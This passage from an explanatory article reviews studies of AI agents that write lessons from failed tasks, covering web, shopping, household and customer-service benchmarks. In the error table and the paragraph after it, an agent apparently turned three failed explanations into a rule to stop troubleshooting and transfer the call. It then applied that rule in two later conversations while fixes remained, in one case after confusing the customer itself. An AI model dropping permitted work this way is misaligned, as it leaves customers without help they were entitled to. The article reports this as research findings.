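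Each agent started with no stored experience and worked through tasks that the same model had already failed three times. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation, customer service, web navigation and online shopping. After failures, the agent reflected on what had happened and updated its written notes, skills or guidance. It received no feedback on whether it had succeeded or failed.

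The updates sometimes helped with the tasks they came from. In web navigation, agents that retried their failed tasks solved between 3.5 and 15.4 per cent of them, depending on the model and the site. On new tasks, most agents did no better than before, and some did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score in the shopping environment fell from 31.1 to 23.8 out of 100. Some improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B, whose shopping score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 with a different method of storing lessons. Extending the household training to 800 tasks did not produce steady improvement.

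Human reviewers then traced how two of the models had turned failures into lessons. They found four kinds of error, and one update could contain several. The last column gives the range across models, methods and environments.

| Error | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Treating part of the failure as a success | An agent that had to look at a statue under a lamp used 20 of its 30 steps on drawers, then recorded exhaustive search as a good strategy | 20–44% |
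| Blaming the wrong cause | An agent accepted a web page with a name similar to the one requested, then advised checking the page's labels, which it had already done | 25–53% |
| Losing the conditions | "Go back before a new search" became "always go back" from a page of results | 20–35% |
| Giving harmful instructions | After three failed explanations to a customer, stop troubleshooting and transfer the call | 23–43% |

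The error in the rule about transferring calls spread to two later conversations, in which the agent cited the rule and transferred the customer while there were still repairs to try. In one of them, the agent had caused the confusion itself by telling the customer to look for internal command names in the phone's menus. If the rule had been in a shared store, other agents could have made the same mistake without having had the conversation that produced the rule.

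Hiding the outcomes probably caused some of these errors, since an agent that doesn't know it failed can easily mistake a bad strategy for a good one. Wang's curator knew the attempt had failed. But when Zhao and colleagues gave their agents the official results and detailed feedback, performance on new tasks improved only a little.

Even correct lessons did not reliably help agents with new tasks. In five combinations of model and environment, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct. Agents then solved slightly more of their old tasks in all five, but in four they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. The lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

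Agents improved more on new tasks when they learned from successes than from failures. The comparison is uneven, because the successes came from tasks the model could already solve in three out of three attempts. Still, Zhao and colleagues' explanation is plausible: a failure shows what went wrong, while a success shows a whole sequence of actions that works. This advantage may matter less for hazards, because an agent can stay off a ledge if it knows only that the ledge is dangerous, whereas an agent that failed to finish a chore needs to know what to do instead.

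### Lessons with conditions attached

*EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each run into smaller goals, such as picking up a hammer. Each stored lesson gives the goal, the conditions in which the lesson applies, what to do or avoid, and the result that shows the agent has reached the goal. A failed run can therefore supply steps that worked as well as warnings about those that didn't.

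Gu and colleagues tested agents on household tasks in a simulator, with and without lessons from earlier runs on other tasks. The agents succeeded in 50.0 per cent of 300 episodes with no stored experience, 62.7 per cent with lessons from successful runs, and 68.0 per cent with lessons from both successful and failed runs. The last gain comes from both the warnings and the useful steps in the failed runs, but the researchers did not measure their effects separately.

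Agents that used the stored lesson most similar to their current goal succeeded in 58.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 64.3 per cent when they also checked that the lesson's conditions held. This check addresses a problem reported by Zhao and colleagues, who found that many of their agents' lessons had lost their conditions.

Lessons also transferred between models. A model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 52.3 to 55.0 per cent of episodes when it used lessons written by two other models, slightly better than a model with 35 billion parameters did without any lessons.

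In the main experiment, stored experience turned 62 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures. That is a good result when a failure only leaves a simulated drill in the wrong place. It would be much worse if, in those eight cases, robots had moved onto a ledge by following a lesson that didn't apply there.
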